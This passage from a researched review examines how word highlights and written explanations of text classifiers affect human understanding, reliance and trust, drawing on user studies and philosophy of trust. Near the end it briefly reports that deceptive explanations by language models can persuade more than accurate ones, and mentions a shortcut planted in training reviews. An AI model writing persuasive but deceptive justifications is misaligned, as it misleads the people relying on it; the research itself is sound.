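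The study acknowledges that it doesn't test faithfulness directly, since the important words come from another model, but it did check whether those words affected DeepSeek. On news articles, removing the supporting words reduced accuracy to 84.8%, compared with 85.4% after removing random words. Removing the opposing words raised it to 87.7%. DeepSeek was therefore somewhat sensitive to the same words, but this doesn't show that any particular reason it gave was true.

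### Written reasons and highlighted words

Highlights are limited in what they can express. Sun points out that highlighting single words can't show how they relate to each other, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it. A sentence can do this easily, and it can also mention evidence against the label. The table compares the two formats for "slow but truly great", assuming that the model works like the toy classifier:

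| | Highlighted words: "truly great" | Written reason: "The film is slow, but the word 'but' shows that the praise is the real verdict" |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Two words | Sixteen words, four times as long as the review |
| Sufficiency | The two words alone give "positive" a probability of 0.92 | The sentence gives away the label, so a test of sufficiency means little |
| Faithfulness | The words did raise the score, but the highlight leaves out "slow" | The sentence correctly treats the praise as stronger than the complaint, but is wrong about "but" |
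| Plausibility | Sensible, but doesn't address the complaint | More convincing, because it explains how the complaint and the praise fit together |

The written reason is more informative here but less accurate, because it makes more claims. Each claim can be tested by deleting a word from the review. Deleting "but" doesn't change the score, which refutes the claim about that word. Deleting "great" flips the label, which confirms that the praise mattered. A reader who sees only the explanation can't run these tests or tell from the wording which half is true.

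## Are shorter explanations easier for people to understand?

Anyone can read "truly great" faster than a sixteen-word sentence about the review, but they may not understand the prediction better. Lei and colleagues penalized every selected word because they assumed that short selections are interpretable, and most later rationale models kept some limit on length. Whether the assumption holds depends on what "understand" means. It could mean that readers can guess the model's label from the explanation, that they read it quickly, or that they are satisfied with it. Researchers have measured all three, and length affects each differently.

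### Reasons for keeping an explanation short

Explanations need some length limit, since otherwise a program could highlight the whole text. But this argument doesn't determine how low the limit should be, and an explanation with 90% of the words would satisfy it.

A stronger reason is that people have limited attention. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen et al., 2019) cites a 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. But one item can combine several smaller ones. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until one notices that they name three American agencies. Likewise, a coherent six-word phrase probably takes less effort than six scattered words, so word count is only a rough measure of a reader's effort.

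Everyday explanations are short too. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews research from philosophy and psychology and concludes that people rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event. One story about a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, contains more than 30 causes, but people mention only a few of them. They tend to choose unusual ones. The space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but people usually leave out the oxygen because it is present at every launch.

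Extra information can also do harm. In an experiment that Miller describes, people predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme. The effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts were chosen at random from his history, so they had apparently assumed that anything they were told mattered. A reader who sees "but" highlighted may make the same assumption, even if the word's weight is 0.

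These findings support choosing what is relevant to the listener, which isn't the same as minimising words. The philosopher Grice's rule for conversation, which Miller applies to explanations, is to be as informative as necessary and no more. A length penalty enforces only the "no more" part. The sufficiency requirement is meant to ensure that the explanation is informative enough, but it tests whether the words are enough for the predictor, which has trained on thousands of such selections, not whether they are enough for a person.

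Preferring simple explanations can also mislead people. Miller describes experiments by Lombrozo in which people explained a patient's symptoms. They tended to choose a single disease over a combination of several unless the combination was considerably more likely.

### Guessing the label from part of a review

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested the assumption that shorter explanations are easier for people to understand. They built LimitedInk, a rationale model that selects a preset share of a text, and had it select 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the words in each of 100 movie reviews, all of which it had labeled correctly. Participants saw only the selected words, with gaps of random length marked by dots. They guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence.

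People do better when they see more of a review, so the researchers also showed randomly chosen stretches of the same total length. In all, 110 online workers completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each, and nobody saw the same review twice.

When participants saw 10% of the text, they guessed the label correctly 61% of the time from LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time from random words. Each figure comes from only about 585 guesses, so chance could easily produce a two-point difference. The results don't show that the rationales were worse than random words, but they give no sign that the rationales helped. Shen and colleagues report a statistically significant difference, but it concerns which labels people chose, not how often they were right.

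Longer rationales did help. The table gives participants' F1 scores on negative reviews:

| Share of the review shown | LimitedInk's rationale | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the benefit starts to level off at about 40%. The 40% figure is approximate, since the score on positive reviews still rose from 0.81 at 40% to 0.85 at 50%.

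The percentages hide how long these rationales were. According to Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, the reviews in this collection average 774 words. A 10% rationale is therefore about 77 words long, several times the length of the beer rationales of Lei and colleagues, and a 40% rationale is about 310 words, which few people would call short. (Ten per cent of "slow but truly great" is less than half a word.)

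Seventy-seven words were not enough, probably because LimitedInk did not choose them well. The people who marked reasons in these reviews highlighted about 82 words on average, so a good selection of 77 may well convey the verdict. At 50% of the text, the setting at which it classified best, LimitedInk found half of what annotators had marked, about as much as a random selection would. People who saw 30% of a movie review in Jain and colleagues' experiment did far better than Shen's participants did with the same share. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the choice of words matters at least as much as their number.

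Shen and colleagues also give an example of what a short rationale can leave out. In a one-sentence review from another collection, a model that selects 20% of the text picks "life-affirming" but drops the "not" before it. The review is positive overall, so the model's positive label is right, and the word is sufficient for it. But a reader of the rationale would believe the critic found the film life-affirming, the opposite of what the critic wrote. This reader would still guess the label correctly, so the rationale would pass a guessing test.

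A related weakness is that LimitedInk had labeled every review correctly, so participants could do well by working out the reviewer's opinion without learning anything about the model. The study also covers only one dataset and one model, and it showed participants the highlights without the rest of the text. A moderator usually sees highlights inside the full comment, where a "not" left out of the highlights is easy to spot. The results therefore apply mainly to rationales that people read instead of the full text.

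### How much evidence there is to show

The right length also depends on the task. Carton and colleagues compared the passages that people had marked as reasons in six datasets. On average, these passages made up 11% of the text in full movie reviews but 35% in short review snippets.

Whether a short explanation helps also depends on the label. In Wikipedia comments, annotators marked about 35% of the text when a comment contained a personal attack and less than 5% when it didn't. One harmless comment reads "makes sense . have a good one ." It is harmless only because it contains no insult anywhere, which no part of it can prove. A moderator therefore learns little from a few highlighted words, however well chosen, about why a classifier left a comment alone.

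Better classifiers may need longer explanations, too. Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, studied explanations that give each word a weight. They used a measure from Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, which is low when a few words have most of the weight. If $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$, the measure is

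$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

For a four-word review, $S$ is 0 if one word has all the weight and 2 if all four have equal weight. The toy classifier's weights of −1, 0, 0.5 and 2 give an $S$ of about 1.38.

Sinha and colleagues trained 24 BERT models of different sizes and compared the best and worst classifiers on four datasets. The best classifier's explanations were less simple on all four, by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, possibly because a good classifier takes more of the text into account, so a short explanation has to leave out more of what it used. But comparing only the two extremes doesn't show that each gain in accuracy makes explanations more complex.

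Three annotators also compared pairs of explanations. They mostly agreed on which explanation was simpler, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 between their choices. They agreed much less on which was easier to make sense of (0.23 to 0.32), and were only slightly more likely to choose the simpler explanation as the easier one. With only three annotators, this is weak evidence about people in general, but it suggests that "simple" and "makes sense" are different judgements.

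### Reading time and satisfaction

The best evidence that shorter explanations save time comes from explanations made of rules. Lage and colleagues wrote rules for choosing meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing a fact would affect it. Each extra line added about a second to their response time, and they rated longer sets as harder to use. Length had no significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

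Each new concept slowed people down by about six seconds, a larger effect than length had. Participants also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept separately and then referred to it by name than when longer lines spelled it out each time. Shortening the lines of an explanation by introducing new terms can therefore make it harder to use.

Length matters more when people have to reproduce a calculation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the apartment-price experiments, people who saw a formula with eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's output, worse even than people who saw no formula. But people also use explanations to compare models. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, a 2020 study, the number of features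 shown had no detectable effect on whether people could identify the more accurate of two models.

People often prefer more detail in written explanations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, most participants disliked highlighted words, though a few valued them for quick reading. Several suggested combining highlights with a written account, and one wanted a short note on why each highlight mattered.

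However, satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to understanding. Participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) rated one kind of explanation most helpful for understanding how a language model reached its answer, even though the researchers had generated it independently of the model's reasoning.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of language models' explanations and found that longer ones raised readers' confidence in the answers but made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. This is a good argument for brevity, though it concerns persuasion rather than ease of reading.

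Short explanations don't always inform people either. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, counted a written explanation as useful if it led people who had answered a question wrongly to correct themselves. Fewer than a fifth of the explanations did so, partly because people had often answered correctly already. Concise explanations tended to be more useful, but no single property reliably predicted usefulness. One useful explanation listed fourteen presidents to show that the economist Alan Greenspan had lived through at least thirteen presidencies. Cutting the list to the three most important names would have made the explanation useless.

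### Choosing a length

The evidence supports limiting the length of explanations, but not setting one limit for all cases, and certainly not defaulting to 10% of the text. When people see only part of a movie review, Shen's results favour showing 30–40% of it with a model like LimitedInk, though a better selector might work with much less. If readers can see the full text, a few highlighted words may be enough to show them where to look.

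Developers could find a suitable length by shortening rationales until readers begin to misjudge the text, checking both which label readers guess and what they think the reviewer meant. The length should also be free to vary, because an insult may take three words to show and a mixed review may take fifty. The original penalty on each selected word allows this better than the newer practice of setting a target share of words, since the selector can use more words when they reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty.

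## Do explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

Even a short explanation doesn't help a moderator decide whether to accept or reject a label if the classifier highlights sensible words as often for its mistakes as for its correct labels.

### Treating an explanation as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an explanation can help. Let $R$ mean that the prediction is right, $W$ that it is wrong, and $E$ that the highlights look sensible. Then

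$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(E \mid R)\,P(R) + P(E \mid W)\,P(W)}$$

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, and sensible highlights accompany 95% of its right predictions. The table compares two cases over 1,000 predictions, one where sensible highlights also accompany 80% of the wrong predictions and one where they accompany only 20%.

| | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Chance that the prediction is right |
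|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible highlights, when 80% of mistakes have them | 855 | 80 | 91% |
| Odd highlights, same classifier | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| Sensible highlights, when 20% of mistakes have them | 855 | 20 | 98% |
| Odd highlights, same classifier | 45 | 80 | 36% |

With the first classifier, sensible highlights raise the chance that a prediction is right only from 90% to 91%. Odd highlights lower it by more, but the prediction is still probably right. If there are only two possible labels, a user who reversed every prediction with odd highlights would be right 875 times out of 1,000, compared with 900 for a user who accepted every prediction. With the second classifier, reversing those predictions would give 935 right answers.

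What matters is therefore how often the classifier's mistakes look sensible, and making an explanation more faithful doesn't necessarily change that. A classifier that labels "great cast, dreadful film" positive because of "great" has made a mistake for a reason that looks fine when highlighted. (The imaginary classifier that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong would be ideal by this standard, although its explanations are unfaithful.)

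The highlights also have to add something to what the user already knows. Someone who has read all of "slow but truly great" can judge the label without them. When the program shows a confidence score, the highlights are useful only if they reveal mistakes that the score doesn't.

### Can a person and a model do better together?

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *complementary performance* for cases where a person and a model together do better than either alone. Without it, the better of the two would do at least as well working alone. The usual obstacle is *over-reliance*, where people follow the model even when it is wrong.

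Several trials had seemed to show that explanations help, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that in all of them the model would have done better without the person. One of these trials, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Half of the 1,600 reviews came from TripAdvisor, and online workers who had only imagined a stay wrote the other half. People were right 54.6% of the time alone and 74.0% with help from a linear classifier, while the classifier alone was right 86.3% of the time. The help raised people's accuracy by almost 20 points, but the classifier alone was about 12 points more accurate still.

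Participants had trouble making sense of the highlights. For example, "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places, but the highlighting didn't show why the word mattered. Marking the ten most important words in a single colour didn't significantly improve accuracy. Accuracy did improve significantly when words typical of fake reviews were red and words typical of genuine ones were green. Adding the classifier's label to the coloured words made no significant further difference. One likely reason is that a review full of red words already reveals the label.

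In an earlier trial with the same reviews, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) gave groups of 80 people different kinds of help. People were right 51.1% of the time with no help, 61.9% with the classifier's label, and 72.5% with the label and highlights. Another group, shown the label and a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate, did at least as well as the group with highlights, at 74.6%.

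The people who saw highlights followed the label 78.7% of the time. Suppose they had done so by rolling dice, without reading the reviews. Since the classifier was right on 87% of the reviews, they would have been right

$$0.787 \times 0.87 + 0.213 \times 0.13 \approx 71.2\%$$

of the time, almost as often as they actually were. Working backwards from the two reported figures, they must have followed about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones. Nearly all of the benefit came from agreeing more often with a good classifier, and hardly any from noticing its mistakes.

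People were also sometimes persuaded by information that should not have persuaded them. They followed the label more often when random words were highlighted than when they saw the label alone, though less often than with real highlights. They also followed it more often when told that the classifier was only 50% accurate, unless the researchers added that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

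### Toxic comments and beer reviews

If people gain mostly by agreeing with a good model, a fairer test of explanations would use a model that is often wrong. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, deliberately chose Wikipedia comments on which their model did badly. They had 480 people read 48 comments each and estimate what share of readers would call each one toxic, choosing from four ranges. The correct answer for each comment came from a separate group of 54 people. The model was right on 37.5% of the comments.

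The trial is especially relevant because it used a rationale model, with a selector and a predictor. People were right 54.4% of the time alone, 52.5% with the model's prediction, and 52.4% with the prediction and the rationale. One group saw a shorter rationale, the single passage from which the predictor could make its most accurate prediction, which is close to a short and sufficient explanation. That group was right 52.6% of the time. None of these differences was significant. The comparison between long and short rationales is weak, though, because the model highlighted little or nothing in about half of the comments.

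Highlights did change the kinds of mistakes people made. Without any help, people underestimated the toxicity of 27.6% of comments and overestimated it for 17.9%. With highlights but no prediction, they underestimated it for 35.3% and overestimated it for 13.3%. Carton and colleagues suspect that people focused on the highlighted text and missed toxic remarks elsewhere. The one clear advantage of highlights was speed. Seeing a prediction slowed people from 10.2 to 11.9 seconds per comment, and adding highlights cut this to 10.0.

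Bansal and colleagues instead used a model about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They chose 50 beer reviews, and the model correctly labeled 84% of them as positive or negative. Participants earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, so copying the model wasn't enough to earn it. With about 100 people in each group, average accuracy was 82% for people alone, 89% for people who saw the model's label and confidence, and 88% for those who also saw highlights. People and the model together achieved complementary performance, but the highlights didn't improve accuracy further. Results were similar for book reviews and for logic questions from law-school admission tests.

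The confidence scores were good evidence. On the 25 beer reviews where the model was most confident, it got 24 right, compared with 18 of the other 25. High confidence therefore accompanied 57% of its right labels but only 12.5% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 4.6. That is nearly as good as the better of the two imaginary classifiers above, whose ratio is 4.75. A person who followed the model on the confident half and decided the rest alone, with the usual 82% accuracy, would be right 89% of the time, exactly what the confidence group achieved. (This assumes that the other half is no harder for people than the average review.)

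Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept the model's label. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations helped even when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see those mistakes themselves.

Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting evidence for both labels, doing so only when the model was unsure, and replacing the computer-generated highlights with ones a person had picked. None of these changes produced a significant improvement over showing only the model's confidence. Participants often liked the explanations anyway. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-picked highlights called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

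The table compares the accuracy of people and models in three of the trials:

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with its prediction | People with its prediction and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 61.9% | 72.5% |
| Toxic comments (Carton and colleagues) | 54.4% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 82% | 84% | 89%, with confidence | 88%, with confidence |

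Highlights raised accuracy only for hotel reviews, where the model was so much better than people that agreeing with it more often was enough.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a reason for these results. An explanation helps someone make a single decision only to the extent that it lets them check whether the model's answer is correct. Learning how the model arrived at the answer usually doesn't let them do that.

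They illustrate this with a maze. The AI predicts whether the maze has a path from entrance to exit, and explains a "yes" by drawing one. Finding a path can take a long time, but anyone can trace the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. A person can therefore accept the answers that check out and work only on the remaining mazes, so the two together can do better than the person alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. The check can confirm a "yes" but can't establish a "no", because another path may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

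Highlighting words doesn't always help a reader catch a wrong prediction. Fok and Weld give the example of a review that begins by praising a film's special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights look reasonable, so the reader can find the mistake only by reading to the end, which amounts to doing the whole task without help.

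The same problem affects sufficient rationales. They contain enough words for the model to make its prediction, but a reader can verify the label only if those words establish that it is correct, whatever the rest of the text contains. Some rationales do this. A sentence in which the reviewer sums up the film as terrible nearly proves that the review is negative, and if a website bans all insults, one highlighted insult proves that a comment breaks the rule. As with the maze, no highlight can prove that a comment is harmless. The participants in the toxicity trial couldn't check even the toxic comments this way, because they had to estimate how many people would object, which they couldn't determine from seeing the insult.

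Fok and Weld support their thesis with a table of earlier studies, which comes to 29 comparisons when one counts each task separately:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Examples of tasks | Number | Did the team outperform both the person and the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Fake reviews, toxicity, reoffending, income, apartment prices | 21 | No |
| No | Sentiment, logic questions, image classification | 3 | Yes, but it also did with only the AI's answer and confidence |
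| Yes | Mazes, quiz questions, questions about Wikipedia or long texts | 5 | Yes |

The match is perfect, but it calls for some caution because Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the studies' results. At least one entry is also debatable. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed a quiz study among those without complementary performance, noting that it didn't report the AI's exact accuracy. The later table counts what appears to be the same study as a success.

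The tasks where explanations helped also differ from the others in ways besides their explanations. Whether a maze has a path is already settled, but no explanation can establish whether a defendant will reoffend next year. A cleaner test would keep the task the same and change only the explanation. Fok and Weld suggest one in which a maze has three exits and the AI predicts which is nearest. They expect that drawing the shortest path to that exit won't help much, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three will, because people can then compare them. Highlighting the evidence for both labels in a beer review also shows people the alternatives, but it didn't help. People still had to weigh the praise against the complaints, which is the hard part of that task and harder than comparing the lengths of two paths.

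### How much does faithfulness matter for one decision?

If explanations are meant to help people verify predictions, one can be useful even if it misdescribes the model's reasoning. For example, an AI could use an obscure statistical method to predict that a maze has an exit, then use a different program to draw the path. The path would not explain how the AI reached its answer, but it would prove the answer right. Conversely, a full list of a large linear model's weights is faithful, but in practice nobody can use it to check the label. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to an isolated decision.

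This seems right for explanations that prove an answer, but less so for those that give a reason to doubt it. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung. This should alarm a doctor only if the AI relied on that part of the image. If the highlight is unfaithful, it could lead the doctor to reject a sound diagnosis.

Such warnings also have limited use. Many wrong predictions have plausible reasons, as with the film review, and a prediction can be right even when its reason is bad. A user who rejects a label because of a strange highlight still has to work out the correct label.

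Content moderation is a possible exception to the thesis, because explanations seem to help there even though verification is difficult. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave people written explanations of the prejudice that a post might imply. On toxic posts that were hard to recognise, machine-written explanations improved performance by 2.4% and expert-written ones by 7.2%. But these explanations also make the answer easier to check, since a moderator who reads that a joke relies on a certain stereotype can go back to the joke and look for it. They may also tell the moderator something new about the post, which is useful even if it doesn't describe any classifier's reasoning.

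Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following predictions that turn out right and rejecting those that turn out wrong. Following a prediction with a 98% chance of being right is a good decision even if the prediction turns out wrong. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI whenever it is *expected* to do better than the person would. By that standard, a user whose own accuracy is at most 69% should follow even the weaker classifier in the first table.

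### What happens when researchers pool the trials

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), combined 370 results from 74 studies. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores accounted for the differences between studies.

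Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used 27 articles to study explanations in classification tasks. People given an AI's prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help, but only a little better than people who saw just the prediction. The reported benefits tended to be larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference. This agrees with a 2024 randomised experiment, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, in which explanations based on features, similar examples or both did not improve reliance compared with advice alone.

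Explanations may help more when users get feedback. Users who learn the correct answer after each case can discover which explanations tend to accompany mistakes, and so learn the probabilities in Bayes' rule from experience. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had combined and found that only 10 had given such feedback.

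Teams given explanations but no feedback performed 0.31 standard deviations below their better member. Teams given both performed 0.30 above, although plausible values ranged from 0.18 below to 0.48 above. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

None of those studies compared groups with and without feedback, so something else about them may explain the pattern, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. A team can also outperform both of its members even if the explanation contributed nothing. In the beer-review trial, participants saw the correct answer after every review, and the highlights still gave no benefit beyond that of the confidence scores. So feedback isn't always enough for people to learn from explanations, though it may be necessary.

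### Explanations by language models

Language models can write fluent arguments for their answers, and a good one might point a reader to evidence that settles the question. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how such arguments affect decisions. Their 320 participants used a short table of facts to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw the prediction of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and some also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

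The explanations had no significant effect on participants' accuracy. People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of this increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at judging which predictions to reject. About 30% of participants did better than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with 23% in the two groups given persuasive explanations, but that difference could be due to chance. Here too, participants learned the correct answer after each case.

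The inputs were tables of facts rather than texts, and current models are more capable than GPT-4o. Marusich and colleagues gave newer models the same instructions, and the output was similar enough that they expect much the same results. More capable models could even make the problem worse if their wrong answers sound more convincing. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and others in which deceptive explanations by language models could be more persuasive than accurate ones.

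Other recent studies have tested aids other than explanations. Marusich and colleagues also describe a study by Bo and others, which found that a constant reminder not to rely too heavily on a language model tended to improve reliance. In their own 2024 experiment, some of the same researchers found that people made better decisions when shown a prediction with its uncertainty than when shown the prediction alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the best kind of support varies by task, and recommends judging support by how well people recover from the AI's errors, not just by how confident they feel.

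The newer trials don't overturn the earlier findings. Written explanations are more flexible than highlights and could help people check predictions better, for instance by quoting the sentence where a reviewer gives the final verdict. But asking a model to justify its answer mostly produces arguments for that answer, whether or not it is right.

### Finding faults in the model

Fok and Weld limit their thesis to single decisions, but explanations can be useful in other ways. If "Posting" is highlighted in a message about atheism, the highlight suggests a fault that may affect thousands of predictions, whether or not that particular label is right. A developer can test for the fault by removing the word. Faithfulness matters a great deal here, because an unfaithful highlight would lead the developer to look for the wrong fault. Explanations can also help people choose between models.

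People may need a different kind of explanation for this purpose, however. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022), participants tried to edit texts so that a classifier became less confident in its label. They saw explanations while practising but not during the final test. When the classifier was a simple linear model, seeing its word weights helped. When it was BERT, common methods of highlighting the important words in each text did not help, but a list of word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did. The list only approximated BERT, but participants could learn from it which words generally push BERT towards each label, which they couldn't easily learn from one highlighted text at a time.

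## Can a prediction deserve trust without any explanation?

When an explanation points to a fault in a classifier, the developer still has to confirm the fault by experiment. If experiments can establish how a classifier behaves, they may be enough to justify trusting it without an explanation.

### Running the model instead of reading it

Max Shen argues in *Trust in AI* (2022) that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model, but that being able to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient. People already trust devices they don't understand. For example, heart patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually stop.

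Shen treats a model as a tool that always gives the same output for the same input and has no motives to worry about, so only its behaviour matters. Like Jacovi, Marasović and their co-authors, Shen starts from a contract, but defines it more exactly. It specifies which inputs the model will receive, how to measure its performance on them, and what counts as success. The model's trustworthiness is then a probability:

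$$P(\text{the model fulfils the contract} \mid \mathcal{B})$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the available evidence about the model's behaviour. It consists of *behaviour certificates*, each pairing a piece of evidence with a conclusion about what the model will do. For example, a low error rate on held-out texts supports the conclusion that the model will do equally well on other texts of the same kind. Some certificates follow from a model's design. A network that has no information about the position of each word and averages over all the words at the end must ignore their order, so we can tell without running it that it will give "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same label.

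Shen suggests grading certificates from 1 to 5 on correctness, relevance to the contract and ease of understanding. A mathematical proof might get a 5 for correctness but a 1 or 2 for relevance. A common mistake with medical models was to test them on patients from one hospital and conclude that they would work at another.

To compare running a model with understanding it, Shen describes a ladder of access:

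| Level | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they don't know the model exists | Someone whose adverts a hidden model selects |
| 1 | See or try a limited number of inputs and outputs | A visitor to a research demo that restricts use |
| 2 | Run the model at will, without seeing inside | A developer testing a spam filter from another company |
| 3 | Run the model and understand how it works | Someone with the toy classifier and its four weights |

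Shen argues that level 2 is sufficient because a contract concerns only behaviour, and someone with level 2 access can measure the model's behaviour on any text, so they don't need to understand its workings. Shen argues that level 2 is also necessary, pointing out that programmers test complicated software rather than just reading the code, and that regulators want trials of a drug however good the theory behind it is.

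The claim about necessity is weaker than it sounds, because Shen concedes that knowing a model's internals can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple. For example, anyone with the toy classifier's weights can predict all its labels without running it.

The claim about sufficiency holds in principle, but it assumes that the tester has the right texts. Eshuijs and colleagues created a shortcut by planting actors' names in 0.3% of their training reviews. If the names were equally rare in a random test set of 1,000 reviews, only about three would contain one. Even if the classifier got all three wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. With Level 2 access, a developer who suspected the names could insert them into a thousand reviews and find the problem in minutes, but the access alone wouldn't show that the names were worth testing.

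Shen acknowledges that testing can take enormous effort and that understanding a model can reduce that effort. Explanations are especially good at showing that a model will fail. For example, an image classifier that recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it will probably miss chocolate sauce without a spoon. But even dozens of sensible-looking explanations wouldn't show that a model works.

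### Reliable processes and unexplained medicines

Philosophers have a more general theory of why trusting an opaque process can be reasonable. According to *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, gives the example of an espresso machine. A good cup tomorrow is more likely if today's good cup came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable one produced it by luck.

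Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. In their theory, *computational reliabilism*, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- tests of whether the program does its mathematics correctly and matches measurements of the real world
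- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which is weak evidence by itself

Standard reliabilism only requires a process to be reliable, even if nobody has shown that it is. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods they use to check the process. This creates a chain of reasons, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where it ends.

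In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and warns against equating reliability with accuracy. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on ID photos to distinguish criminals from other people, and reported about 95% accuracy. When they trained it on random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result wasn't due to overfitting. Durán argues that this still doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal because of their face. Reliability also depends on things like scientific standards and expert scrutiny.

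This makes the theory more plausible, but it also brings back some of the demand for reasons. People reject the criminality classifier partly because they know that its only input is a face. But they can know this with only level 1 access and without an explanation of any individual prediction.

Doctors have often had good evidence that a treatment works before they understood why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false.

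Defenders of opaque medical AI conclude that doctors should care more about careful testing than about explanations, and should use each system only for the exact task on which it has been shown to work. Some have called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate system misses more diseases. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against this charge. An earlier version of the paper points out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and an accurate system does no good if doctors won't use it. But this preference doesn't show which system is reliable, since people can accept an unreliable system or reject a reliable one.

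Testing the newsgroup classifier only on held-out messages from the same collection was like testing a drug only on more patients from the same ward. A text classifier also needs repeated testing because people's writing changes from year to year, whereas aspirin's chemistry doesn't.

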